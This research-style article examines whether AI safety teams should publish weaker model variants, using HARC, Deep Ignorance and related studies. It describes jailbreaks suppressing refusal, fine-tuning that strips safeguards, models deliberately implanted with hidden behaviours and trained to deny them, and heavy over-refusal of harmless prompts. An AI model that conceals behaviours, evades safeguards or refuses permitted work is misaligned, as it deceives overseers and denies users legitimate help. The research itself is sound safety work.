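# Should researchers publish inferior safety variants alongside the method they recommend?

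## What an inferior safety variant is and what can be published of it

A safety method is a technique for making a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, less likely to help with harmful requests. Researchers developing one usually train many versions of a model, compare them on tests and advise others to use one of them, the recommended method. Each version trained along the way is a safety variant. An inferior safety variant is one that its makers judged worse than the recommended method or never meant anybody to use. A team can publish all of a variant or only part of it, such as the test scores without the model or the model without its training data.

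### How one project produces many variants

Safety researchers usually start with a base model that another organisation has trained and released. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is a common choice. It has about eight billion weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run and change the model. Retraining all the weights takes a lot of computing power, so many researchers instead train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when loaded with it. The most common kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation.

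Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that a model's internal activity carries one signal for recognising harm and a separate signal for refusing, and that successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) suppress one or both. Their recipe trains an adapter so that the two signals rise together on harmful requests. The training adds up four penalties. Two apply when the signals stay below a set margin on a harmful request, one while the model reads the prompt and one while it writes the answer. A drift penalty applies when the model's behaviour on harmless prompts moves away from the base model's, and a refusal penalty applies when the model fails to produce refusal text on harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B the adapter has 84 million weights, about 1% as many as the base model. The strength of each penalty and the size of the margin are settings, and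 in a sweep researchers try several combinations of such settings to see which works best.

Researchers compare variants mainly by two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests, often disguised, that the model answers. If it answers 12 of 100 disguised requests for bomb instructions, the rate is 12%. Over-refusal is the share of harmless test requests that the model declines, such as a request to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. Lower is better for both, but teams count differently. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals, such as "I cannot". Chua and colleagues used a second language model as a judge. According to their appendix, their figure is a rescaled average of harmfulness scores from 1 to 5, so a 0.43 in their tables does not necessarily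 mean that 43% of the attacks worked.

Teams test baselines, meaning the untreated model and rival methods, so that they can compare scores. Chua and colleagues used six baselines. On Llama-3.1-8B, the untreated model had an average attack score of 0.430 and refused 10.9% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. HARC reduced these figures to 0.092 and 3.5%. Rival methods also have settings, and tuning them produces more versions. For *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, researchers adjusted the strength of one rival until it was about as safe as the others.

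Another source of variants is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Chua and colleagues trained one version of Llama on refusal text alone and another with the drift penalty added. The penalty reduced needless refusals on XSTest from 23.9% to 6.5%, but it also made the model somewhat less safe, raising its average score over three attacks from 0.180 to 0.233.

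A variant is dominated if another variant does at least as well on every measure used and better on at least one. On Llama, HARC dominates CAST, a rival that adds a refusal signal while the model runs. HARC scores better on all four attacks, both over-refusal tests and all five tests of general ability. HARC does not dominate RepBend, a rival that changes the model's internal activity through training. RepBend refused 88% of the XSTest prompts, which would make it useless to most people, but its average attack score of 0.078 is slightly better than HARC's. A variant can therefore be inferior in the ordinary sense without being dominated, and establishing dominance requires checking more than one table of results.

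### Five kinds of leftover variant

The over-refusing version stops attacks by refusing far too much. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, drew 64 responses from Llama-3-8B to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests, kept the requests that worked some of the time, and trained the model to refuse the harder half of them. The attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusal of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, and refusal of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%. A control version trained only on ordinary harmless prompts refused 32.4% of the jailbreak-style ones, so most of the increase came from the harmful training prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless jailbreak-style prompts to the training data reduced refusal of such prompts to 49.0% and raised the attack success rate to 5.1%.

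A failed defence does not give the protection its makers wanted, or breaks something else in giving it. Chua and colleagues retrained Circuit Breakers, an earlier method that diverts the internal activity harmful text sets off, on the base model Qwen-2.5-7B. They raised the training from 150 steps to 500 and tried different layers of the model, but the average attack score fell only from 0.632 to 0.509. Jha reports a less obvious failure in *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, after training an adapter for a guard model, a small model that sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial. The adapter raised the share of unsafe items caught from 71.5% to 79.3%, but the guard no longer labelled any of the 2,275 test items controversial, whereas the original had labelled 122 that way.

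The weaker setting comes from changing a value in the recommended recipe or leaving out a part, as in an ablation. One example is *HARC ablation LoRA adapters*, which the user autoRiver posted on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. It contains ten adapters made with the HARC recipe, five for each of two base models. They differ in the strength of the drift penalty (1, 5, 10 or 20) and in the margin (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7). None uses the combination that Chua and colleagues recommend, 10 and 0.5, and autoRiver states no tie to their team. Chua and colleagues say they did not sweep the strength of this penalty, so the adapters could fill a gap, but autoRiver gives no test scores. Calling these adapters weaker is a guess based on the paper's recommendation, and one of them may well turn out better.

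The untreated baseline is often already public. Anyone could download Llama-3.1-8B before Chua's team worked on it, so republishing it would have added nothing. Some teams have to build their own baseline. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether removing text related to biological weapons from the training data prevents a model from learning about the subject. For a fair comparison, they needed a model of the same design trained on unfiltered data. They released that model along with versions trained on data that had passed through a stronger and a weaker filter.

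Finally, researchers make some inferior models faulty on purpose, to study the fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, and the combinations gave 56 models. Other researchers can use these models to test tools for finding hidden faults, because the behaviour implanted in each one is on record.

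One model can be more than one kind of inferior variant. Chua's team built a version of RepBend on Qwen as a rival baseline, but it refused every harmless prompt in both over-refusal tests, so it is also an over-refusing version.

### What a team can publish of a variant

Researchers can publish a variant's summary numbers, answers to individual test items, code and settings, training data, and weights. Summary numbers need only one table row per variant. Answers to individual items take more space, but they let a reader see which prompts a variant got wrong and whether two variants with the same average fail on the same prompts. Researchers seldom release them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited papers on shrinking models, a neighbouring field, and found that none of the 16 eligible sources had released item-level outputs matched to the task.

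Others can retrain a variant if they have its code and settings. Chua and colleagues published their code and settings, used public training data, and trained each of their smaller models on a single high-end processor. A reader with similar equipment could in principle rebuild the ablation versions without being given the weights. Training data is more often the obstacle. Jha did not redistribute a corpus derived from a dataset with research-only access terms. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filters had removed, as a precaution.

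Publishing the weights means publishing the variant itself, either as a complete model or, if the team trained an adapter, as a much smaller file. Microsoft's *HARC* repository, which holds the adapters for both base models, takes up 692 megabytes. Anyone with the weights can ask the variant any question, including ones its makers never tried, and can train it further. Publication is permanent because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded, a point that O'Brien and colleagues quote from the International AI Safety Report.

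Teams combine these five in different ways, as the following cases show.

| Kind of variant | Example | What the makers published |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusing version | The version that Gupta and colleagues trained on the hardest prompts | Numbers, code and settings |
| Failed defence | The guard adapter by Jha | Numbers, item-level verdicts, settings, weights |
| Weaker setting | The ten adapters from autoRiver | Settings and weights, no numbers |
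| Untreated baseline | The unfiltered model by O'Brien and colleagues | Numbers, code and settings, training data, weights |
| Model made faulty on purpose | The 56 models by Sheshadri and colleagues | Numbers, code and settings, training data, weights |

Some teams limit what they release because of file size and legal terms. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of how to check a language model's reasoning, releases code and predictions for each test item. It leaves out the model's raw output and the weights because of their size and the conditions attached to the original models and data. Other teams limit releases because of potential harm. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, has a policy of releasing no harmful prompts and no model that amplifies harm beyond its base model. That policy would allow researchers to publish many over-refusing versions but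 not some failed defences.

Most of the releases in the table include more than is usual in the field. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to check what was released with a sample of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 687 papers it fully verified, 33% had code, data and weights available, 44% lacked weights and 13% lacked code. The rest had no experiments or depended on material that outsiders could not get. These figures cover machine learning in general, and *RECLAIM* did not count how often a release includes anything besides the recommended version.

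HARC is probably typical of safety projects that do release weights. The paper's tables and appendices cover at least 22 trained versions of the two smaller base models, including ablations, retrained rivals and repeat runs from different random starting points. Microsoft's *HARC* collection on Hugging Face offers one version for each base model, and readers get only scores for the rest. One of the unreleased versions, which Chua and colleagues call the strongest configuration on Llama, follows the HARC adapter with a second round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Its average attack score was 0.015, but it over-refused more than plain HARC. Microsoft's *HARC* model card, the document that accompanies the download, describes only the plain recipe.

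Papers normally report the numbers for inferior variants already, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to release the weights. Supporters of release want the result checked and explained. With the weights, outsiders could rerun the comparison, try attacks that the original team left out, and examine why one version works where another fails. Opponents worry about misuse and misconfiguration. Someone with bad intentions might run a poorly protected variant, or study a failed defence for ways around its successor. An honest user might deploy the wrong variant, or the right one with the wrong settings, and end up with a system that refuses too little or too much.

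## Checking that a variant really is inferior

Before a team decides what to publish about a leftover variant, it has to know whether the variant is worse than the recommended one, and in what respect. The strictest standard is what economists call Pareto dominance. Suppose the team scores its variants on k measures, m₁ to mₖ, converting them where necessary so that higher is better (an attack success rate of 12% becomes a resistance of 88%). Variant A dominates variant B if mᵢ(A) ≥ mᵢ(B) for every measure i, and mⱼ(A) > mⱼ(B) for at least one measure j. Someone who cares only about those measures then has no reason to choose B over A, however they weight them.

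The result holds only for the measures on the list. If B resists some new attack better than A does, adding that attack ends the dominance, and no further measure can restore it. A new measure can make B dominated only if A and B had tied on everything before. A team that uses few measures will therefore tend to find more dominated variants than a team that uses many. Averaging also tends to increase the number of dominated variants. If A is at least as good as B on each of four attacks, it is at least as good on their average, but it can also have a better average while doing worse on one attack.

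### HARC and its rivals on two base models

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with the untreated model and five rival methods on 11 measures: four attacks, two sets of harmless prompts (XSTest and CoCoNot) and five tests of general ability. They also tested HARC followed by DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table below gives the average attack score (lower is better), the share of XSTest prompts refused (lower is better) and the average ability score (higher is better).

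| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | Refusals | Ability | Qwen-2.5-7B: attacks | Refusals | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.714 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.647 | 0.257 | 0.339 | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 0.488 | 0.645 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.666 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.551 | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.462 |
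| CAST | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.559 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.717 |
| HARC + DPO | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.660 | 0.260 | 0.057 | 0.711 |

HARC dominates six of the seven other versions on the Qwen averages, but only one on the 11 separate measures. That one is plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers and refusals. It does worse than HARC on every measure, though sometimes by very little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 200 of 250 right and HARC got 201.

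On Llama, the same method loses to HARC on all the averages but wins three of the 11 columns. It does slightly better on two ability tests, and it scores 0.047 against HARC's 0.060 (lower is better) on PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Someone worried mainly about PAIR could reasonably prefer it. CAST is the only method that HARC dominates on Llama, and HARC does not dominate it on Qwen. Neither method is therefore inferior to HARC on both base models.

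Some of these variants only narrowly avoid being dominated. Circuit Breakers on Qwen, the previous section's example of a failed defence, ties with HARC on GSM8K and scores 0.512 against HARC's 0.510 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a difference of one prompt keeps Circuit Breakers from being dominated.

RepBend on Qwen is also undominated, even though it is useless. It beats HARC on all four attacks, with an average attack success rate of 0.019 against 0.133, but it refused every harmless prompt and satisfied the instructions in only 0.4% of the IFEval prompts. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a rival could dominate it only by stopping every attack as well. Being undominated is therefore weak evidence of quality. A team can deal with this by setting minimum requirements before comparing versions, such as answering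 at least 90% of harmless prompts.

Whether a variant is inferior can also depend on the size of the base model. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, HARC beats the untreated model on all the averages. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, HARC no longer dominates the untreated model, even on averages, because it refused more harmless prompts (3.5% against 0.4% on XSTest and 14.8% against 2.7% on CoCoNot) and its ability average was lower (0.785 against 0.798).

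Each row of the table comes from a single training run. Chua's team repeated HARC from three random starting points and found little variation, but ran each rival once. The team also retrained Circuit Breakers itself and wrote its own implementation of RepBend from the published description. For CAST, it used the settings of the original demonstration on both base models. CAST loses to HARC on Llama with those settings, but its inventors might get better results from it.

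Some of HARC's own ablation variants are not clearly worse than the full method either. One Llama variant applies the coupling penalty only while the model writes its answer. It averaged 0.113 over three attacks, against 0.120 for full HARC (lower is better), and its average ability was higher. But it refused 7.8% of XSTest prompts, against 3.5% for full HARC. The choice between them depends on how much a user minds needless refusals.

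### Deep Ignorance before and after tampering

The Deep Ignorance models show how much one missing measure can matter. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of them with text related to biological weapons and some without it. EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, gives scores for 15 of them in its model card and summarises those scores in two averages.

The biothreat average should be low and the general average should be high. The biothreat average combines two versions of WMDP-Bio, which tests harmless biology knowledge as a proxy for knowledge useful to a weapon maker. One version has 868 multiple-choice questions, and the other has 1,076 cloze questions, which never show the model the possible answers side by side. The general average covers MMLU (factual knowledge), PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing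 a plausible continuation).

Some of the models also received safeguards after their main training. One safeguard is circuit breaking, the method from Circuit Breakers, aimed here at the unwanted subject. The other is latent adversarial training, which trains the model further while disturbing its internal activity in ways meant to bring out the unwanted behaviour. The table shows seven of the 15 models.

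| Model | Biothreat average | General average | A model that beats it on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 39.66% | 56.05% | Unfiltered with both safeguards |
| Unfiltered, first training stage only | 37.16% | 60.24% | None |
| Main weak-filter model | 30.38% | 57.88% | Weak filter with both safeguards |
| Strong-filter model | 29.90% | 55.53% | Unfiltered with both safeguards |
| Weak filter with both safeguards | 26.92% | 58.00% | None |
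| Unfiltered with both safeguards | 25.93% | 56.43% | Strong filter with both safeguards |
| Strong filter with both safeguards | 25.87% | 56.60% | None |

On these averages, nine of the 15 models are dominated, including the two filtered models that O'Brien's team studied most closely. A team that relied on the averages would conclude that filtering was inferior because the later safeguards did the same job better. It would also have to keep the unfiltered model from the first training stage, which has no safeguard, because no other model has a higher general average.

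The unfiltered model with both safeguards dominates the strong-filter model on the averages, but not on every benchmark. It does much better on the multiple-choice questions, where lower scores are better (27.42% against 35.37%). On the cloze questions, both models score 24.44%, about what guessing would produce. The strong-filter model scores higher on MMLU and HellaSwag. Its general average is lower because it is 4.56 points behind on LAMBADA, and without LAMBADA it would be slightly ahead.

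The model card's scores also don't cover tamper resistance, which was one of the main reasons for filtering. O'Brien's team tested it by imitating an attacker and training the models further on scientific papers related to WMDP-Bio. The training made two passes through the papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (word fragments), and the team ran this attack four times. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores below the unfiltered baseline on WMDP-Bio after the attack.

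The filtered models passed, but the circuit-broken model failed, returning to baseline levels after minor tampering, O'Brien and colleagues report. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The team estimates that filtering has a more than tenfold advantage over safeguards added after training. For someone publishing weights, this reverses the order in the table, and the unfiltered model with both safeguards no longer dominates the strong-filter model.

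Another test also favours circuit breaking. The team had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generate 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the tested models each question with the abstract containing its answer. Filtered models did well because the abstracts supplied information they had not learned in training, but filtered models with circuit breaking added did not. None of the models withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. The best safeguard therefore depends on whether the people using the model can retrain it, supply it with relevant text, or do both.

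Harmful fine-tuning can remove HARC's protection, as it can with other safeguards added late. On Llama, HARC's protection fell to the untreated model's level after about 160 harmful training examples, roughly the same number as for plain supervised fine-tuning, while Circuit Breakers kept partial protection until about 400. Chua's team says it designed HARC against attacks made through prompts. But a reader who adds tamper resistance to the 11 measures has one more reason not to call Circuit Breakers inferior.

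Tamper resistance is also hard to measure. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of the Deep Ignorance models and found that their ranking can vanish or reverse between mathematically equivalent forms of the same model. The reversal in favour of filtering has therefore been shown only for particular attacks, and a team should state which attacks it ran. Newer methods can also change the ranking. *DETER* (2026) suppressed the unwanted subject during the main training and counted how many tokens of further training each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. It found its models substantially harder to retrain than filtered ones, but with some limited loss in other abilities, so the method is not better than filtering in every respect.

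### When a broken model looks safe or unsafe

A variant can also get the wrong label because it has lost the ability to answer properly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on ordinary tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some of the models had learned to answer science quizzes with a single letter, and they often answered the unsafe questions the same way. The guard model Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Llama Guard flagged 48.7% of the replies from the most accurate version of Qwen-3-4B trained on the quiz, compared with 27.0% for the original model. A team looking only at the safety score would conclude that the training had made the model dangerous.

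The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that produces nonsense gives an attacker nothing useful, so a judge that looks for harmful content may score it as very safe. In the HARC comparison, the over-refusal judge is instructed to count off-topic and content-free replies as refusals. RepBend's 100% over-refusal rate on Qwen could therefore include replies that were not refusals in the usual sense. Its score of 0.100 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, is a reason to suspect this, but someone would have to read the replies to find out.

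Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and high values suggest the text may be incoherent. They also argue that researchers should first choose a concrete task and train each version until it does that task well, so that safety comparisons involve models people would use.

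They followed this advice when they compared ordinary LoRA training with SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety. The results below are for one base model, Qwen-3-8B, and use the most accurate version of each method.

| Training task | Method | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | LoRA | 76.80% | 7.03% |
| School mathematics | SafeLoRA | 81.58% | 5.86% |
| Science questions | LoRA | 77.73% | 5.71% |
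| Science questions | SafeLoRA | 75.93% | 9.74% |

SafeLoRA dominates LoRA after training on mathematics, but changing only the training task to science reverses the result. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. The choice of judge also mattered. For the smallest Llama, the share of harmful answers fell during training while the share of requests it complied with rose. Any claim that a variant is inferior should therefore name the prompts and the judge.

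### Telling a real difference from luck

Scores on a limited set of prompts depend partly on luck. A team normally gives all its variants the same prompts, so it can compare them prompt by prompt, which is usually more informative than comparing totals. The standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test. It uses only the prompts on which exactly one of the two variants succeeds, and tests whether one variant succeeds on more of them than chance would plausibly explain.

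Suppose a team tries 100 attacks, and 12 of them break variant B while 6 break variant A. If all six that break A also break B, then the variants differ on six attacks, and A does better on all six. Coin tosses would give a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. If only three attacks break both variants, then A does better on nine attacks and B on three, and coin tosses would give a split that lopsided about 15% of the time. A table of results would show 12% and 6% in both cases. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the team publishes the outcome of each attack.

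*EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, used this test because every attack task ran both with and without the defence. Over 1,050 pairs, the defence blocked 385 attacks that succeeded without it and let through 11 that failed without it. The overall improvement is clear. The 11 cases are also worth publishing because they may reveal a weakness that the defence introduced.

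McNemar's test does not suit graded scores such as the 1-to-5 harmfulness ratings behind the HARC table. For those, a team can use the bootstrap, which means taking the difference between two variants on each prompt and resampling the differences thousands of times to get a confidence interval. *StateFence* (2026), a study of defences for security agents, used paired bootstrap intervals alongside McNemar's test. It found that defences matched to the agent's task reduced the risk in triage and response, but broad filtering substantially increased attack success where the suspicious text was itself the evidence the agent had to recover. Another option is a permutation test, which flips the sign of each difference at random to show what chance alone would produce. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) used this test and pointed out that separate intervals for each variant discard the information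 in the pairing.

Both tests assume that the pairs are independent, and often they are not. The fraud study's 80 pairs came from 20 cases, each run with two models and two random seeds. *RuntimeTickets* (2026), which presents another defence for agents, shows how this can affect a result. Counting every attack run separately gave a p-value of 0.03 for its advantage over a simpler defence. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the defences were equally good.) Counting matched pairs of tasks instead gave 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Chua's team used 100 harmful requests per attack. If several attacks disguise the same request, treating four attacks as 400 independent trials would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

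Dominance also requires A to be at least equal on every measure. An ordinary significance test cannot establish that, because it may fail to find a difference only because the test was too small. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) makes this point in its comparison of original and modified security agents: "A wide interval is not an equivalence test." A team should instead run a non-inferiority test, which means deciding in advance how large a loss it would regard as negligible, say two percentage points, and then checking that the confidence interval rules out anything larger.

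Many published comparisons are too small to pass this test. If two variants disagreed on 25 of 250 mathematics problems, the 95% interval would extend about four points either side of the observed difference in accuracy. HARC's one-problem lead over supervised fine-tuning on Qwen therefore does not rule out HARC being more than two points worse at mathematics. Perfect scores also leave uncertainty. If none of 100 attacks works, the Wilson interval, which is reliable for rates near zero, still runs up to 3.7%. For *RuntimeTickets*, the interval for the rate of needless blocking ran from 0.0% to 9.2%.

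The Deep Ignorance scores include one clear difference between models and one doubtful one. On the multiple-choice questions, the strong-filter model gave 69 more correct answers than the unfiltered model with both safeguards, far more than chance would explain. The strong-filter model with both safeguards dominates that unfiltered model on average scores. But on the biothreat tests, this result depends on a difference of three questions in one direction and five in the other, out of 1,944. It would be more accurate to call these two models equally good on biothreat knowledge.

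None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. Training again with a different random seed gives a slightly different model, and testing one model on more prompts does not show how much the two would differ. Most teams can afford to retrain an adapter, but usually not a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. In that case, the result supports a claim about that particular model, not about the method.

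### A checking procedure

A team can put these points together in the following order.

1. List the measures before looking at the scores. Include attacks, over-refusal, general ability and coherence. Add tamper resistance if outsiders will get the weights.
2. Set minimum requirements, such as a maximum rate of over-refusal. A variant that misses one is unfit for use, whether or not another variant dominates it.
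3. Give rival methods a fair amount of tuning and train the important variants with several seeds. Where that costs too much, report that there was only one run.
4. Test all variants on the same prompts, with the same judge, and keep every answer. If the team picked its recommended method from many candidates by their test scores, it should use fresh prompts here, because the winner's score will be flattering.
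5. Read some of the answers, starting with variants whose scores are unusually good or bad. Nonsense is easy to spot by eye.
6. Compare the variants on each measure separately. Two variants that trade places between columns are alternatives, even if one has better averages.
7. For each remaining claim of dominance, run a non-inferiority test on every measure, using paired differences and grouping related prompts. All of these tests have to succeed. Then look for at least one real improvement, with a correction for the number of measures tried. Under Holm's method, a common correction, the smallest of 11 p-values must be below about 0.0045.
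8. State the result together with its conditions: the rival variant, the measures, the base model, the prompts, the judge and the number of training runs.

Many leftover variants will fail step 7 only because the tests were small. A team can still advise against using them, but it should call them "not recommended" rather than "dominated". Others, such as autoRiver's ten HARC adapters, cannot go through the procedure until someone has scored them. A team should recheck even a well-supported verdict when a new attack appears, because a single attack that the variant resists better than the recommended method is enough to overturn it.

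## What the other variants add to the evidence

A variant that nobody should use can still be good evidence. Other researchers can use it to find out what caused a result, check that a rival method was tested fairly, judge how much luck contributed to the recommended method's result, and run tests that nobody had thought of when the team published. Published scores are enough for some of these purposes, but others require the model weights.

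### Finding what caused an effect

If two models differ in only one way and behave differently, that difference is probably the cause. Ablations rely on this reasoning, and so does the Deep Ignorance collection, for which EleutherAI lists 18 models of the same size and design. O'Brien's team trained them in two stages, first on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on about 50 billion tokens of scientific text, instructions and more web text. The team varied the filter in each stage (none, extra weak, weak or strong) and kept the other training settings the same.

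Six of the 18 models went through both training stages with nothing added, and four stopped after the first stage. Another six are copies of three fully trained models with circuit breaking added, either alone or with latent adversarial training. The last two were also trained on deliberately false biology text. A reader can compare a filtered model with the unfiltered one to see what filtering did, and compare either with its circuit-broken copy to see what circuit breaking did. They can also check whether filtering and circuit breaking work better together. For most of the models, the team also released snapshots from during training, 101 from the first stage and 11 from the second, so researchers can see when a model learns a piece of knowledge.

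The unfiltered model also helped O'Brien and colleagues rule out another explanation for their main result. The filtered models might have scored badly on WMDP-Bio, the biology test, because the filter had removed text that looked like exam questions. To test this, the team trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two percentage points and the gap between them stayed just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap.

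The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the filter's effect. Filtering leaves less text, so the filtered models train on some of it more than once to reach the same total number of tokens. The collection also has only one model for each combination of treatments, so small differences could come from the training run rather than the filter.

Scores are enough to show what caused an effect that the original team measured. For example, Chua and colleagues' table shows that their drift penalty reduced needless refusals. But readers would need both adapters to find out how the penalty changed the model's internal activity. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers have done little work on how a model that never learned something differs internally from one that learned it and had it suppressed. Studying that difference takes the weights of both kinds of model, including the kind the team doesn't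 recommend.

### Giving the rival method a fair trial

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the methods they hope to beat. Machine learning has a history of such uneven tuning. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases from 2018. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom found that an older type of language model outperformed more recent ones when it was trained properly. Lucic and colleagues tested newer versions of a well-known image-generating method and found no evidence that they consistently beat the original, despite the claims in the papers that introduced them.

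The same could be true of some losing methods in safety papers. Chua's version of RepBend was useless on Qwen, which may be because RepBend is a bad method for that model or because this copy of it went wrong. RepBend's inventors could probably tell which from the model's answers, without the weights. If the answers were nonsense, they could look for the fault in the published settings and retrain the adapter. For a model that cost more to train, they would want the weights. O'Brien's team released its circuit-broken models, so the inventors of Circuit Breakers can test whether they are good examples of the method.

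O'Brien and colleagues left out another rival, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate to train and because earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent. Skipping it was a reasonable way to save a limited budget. But outsiders are likely to train a delicate method badly, so the inventors of such a method have the most to gain from seeing the version that lost.

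Teams should also report the tuning budget: how many settings they tried for each method and how much computing time they used. This takes a line or two in a table. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the team tried ten settings for the recommended method and only one for the alternative, which would affect the comparison even if nobody made a mistake.

### How choosing the best variant flatters it

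Suppose a team trains ten equally good variants, each of which would answer 13% of all possible harmful requests, and tests each on 100 such requests. The standard error, or typical error due to the choice of prompts, is √(0.13 × 0.87 / 100), about 3.4 percentage points. Some variants will score above 13% and some below, and the team will recommend the one with the lowest score.

If the ten errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will on average fall about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate of 13%, at roughly 8%. The gap is about 1.16 standard errors for five variants and 2.0 for 27. If the team also tested one version of a rival method with the same true rate, its paper would typically report a five-point improvement where there was none. This can happen without any dishonesty, if the team simply chooses its best score and reports it accurately.

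Publishing all ten scores largely solves the problem. Readers would see that the scores average about 13% and differ by about as much as chance would predict, and they wouldn't need the nine losing variants' weights to see it. Testing the winner on fresh prompts does require its weights, but the team is publishing those anyway. Using more prompts would also help, though slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many. In this example, the team would need about 2,700 prompts to bring the average overstatement of the winner's performance below one point.

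In practice the ten errors are not independent, because the team gives all its variants the same prompts. If the prompts are easy to resist, every variant looks safer and none gains an advantage over the others. Let ρ be the correlation between the variants' scores, meaning how closely they would rise and fall together if the team drew new prompts. Picking the best score then overstates that variant's safety by only √(1 − ρ) times as much as it would if the errors were independent. The scores can still all be too low or too high together, and choosing among the variants does not affect that error.

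Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in five versions of a small Qwen model, using a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. It was 0.46 when they imagined drawing new questions and 0.92 when they imagined drawing new subjects for the knowledge test. At those values, the best of the ten safety variants would appear to have an attack success rate of about 9% or 11.5%, respectively, instead of 8%. Picking the best variant makes the attack success rate look too low, and testing every variant on the same prompts can therefore remove only a quarter of that error or most of it. Safety tests may give different correlations, but a team that publishes the result for each prompt lets readers calculate them.

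Yang and Chen also calculated the lead a company would need to show that it had really beaten a competitor if it had secretly tried 27 variants. Depending on how correlated the variants were, the required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 independent attempts. Few published leads are large enough for this calculation to matter. On one public leaderboard, 391 of the 394 leads over the next model were too small to be convincing even if each company had tried only one variant.

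Picking the highest scorer inflates its score on real benchmarks too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this excess for 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the tasks, ranking the models again and checking how much the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task programming test, the excess was 0.9 points, more than the margin by which a new model typically took the lead in 2025. To check the method, they chose the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. Correcting the winner's score with their method reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. A safety team could use the same correction if it had kept every variant's result on every prompt.

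### The dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena

Companies also choose among variants before they release a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. The paper counted 27 private models that Meta tested there from January to March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. A company could release its favourite and leave the other scores unpublished.

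Singh's team then tried this itself. It entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The team also simulated the benefit of private testing but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

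LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. Each interval extended about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 points could easily arise by chance. But a company that submits two copies and keeps the higher score benefits from such chance gaps.

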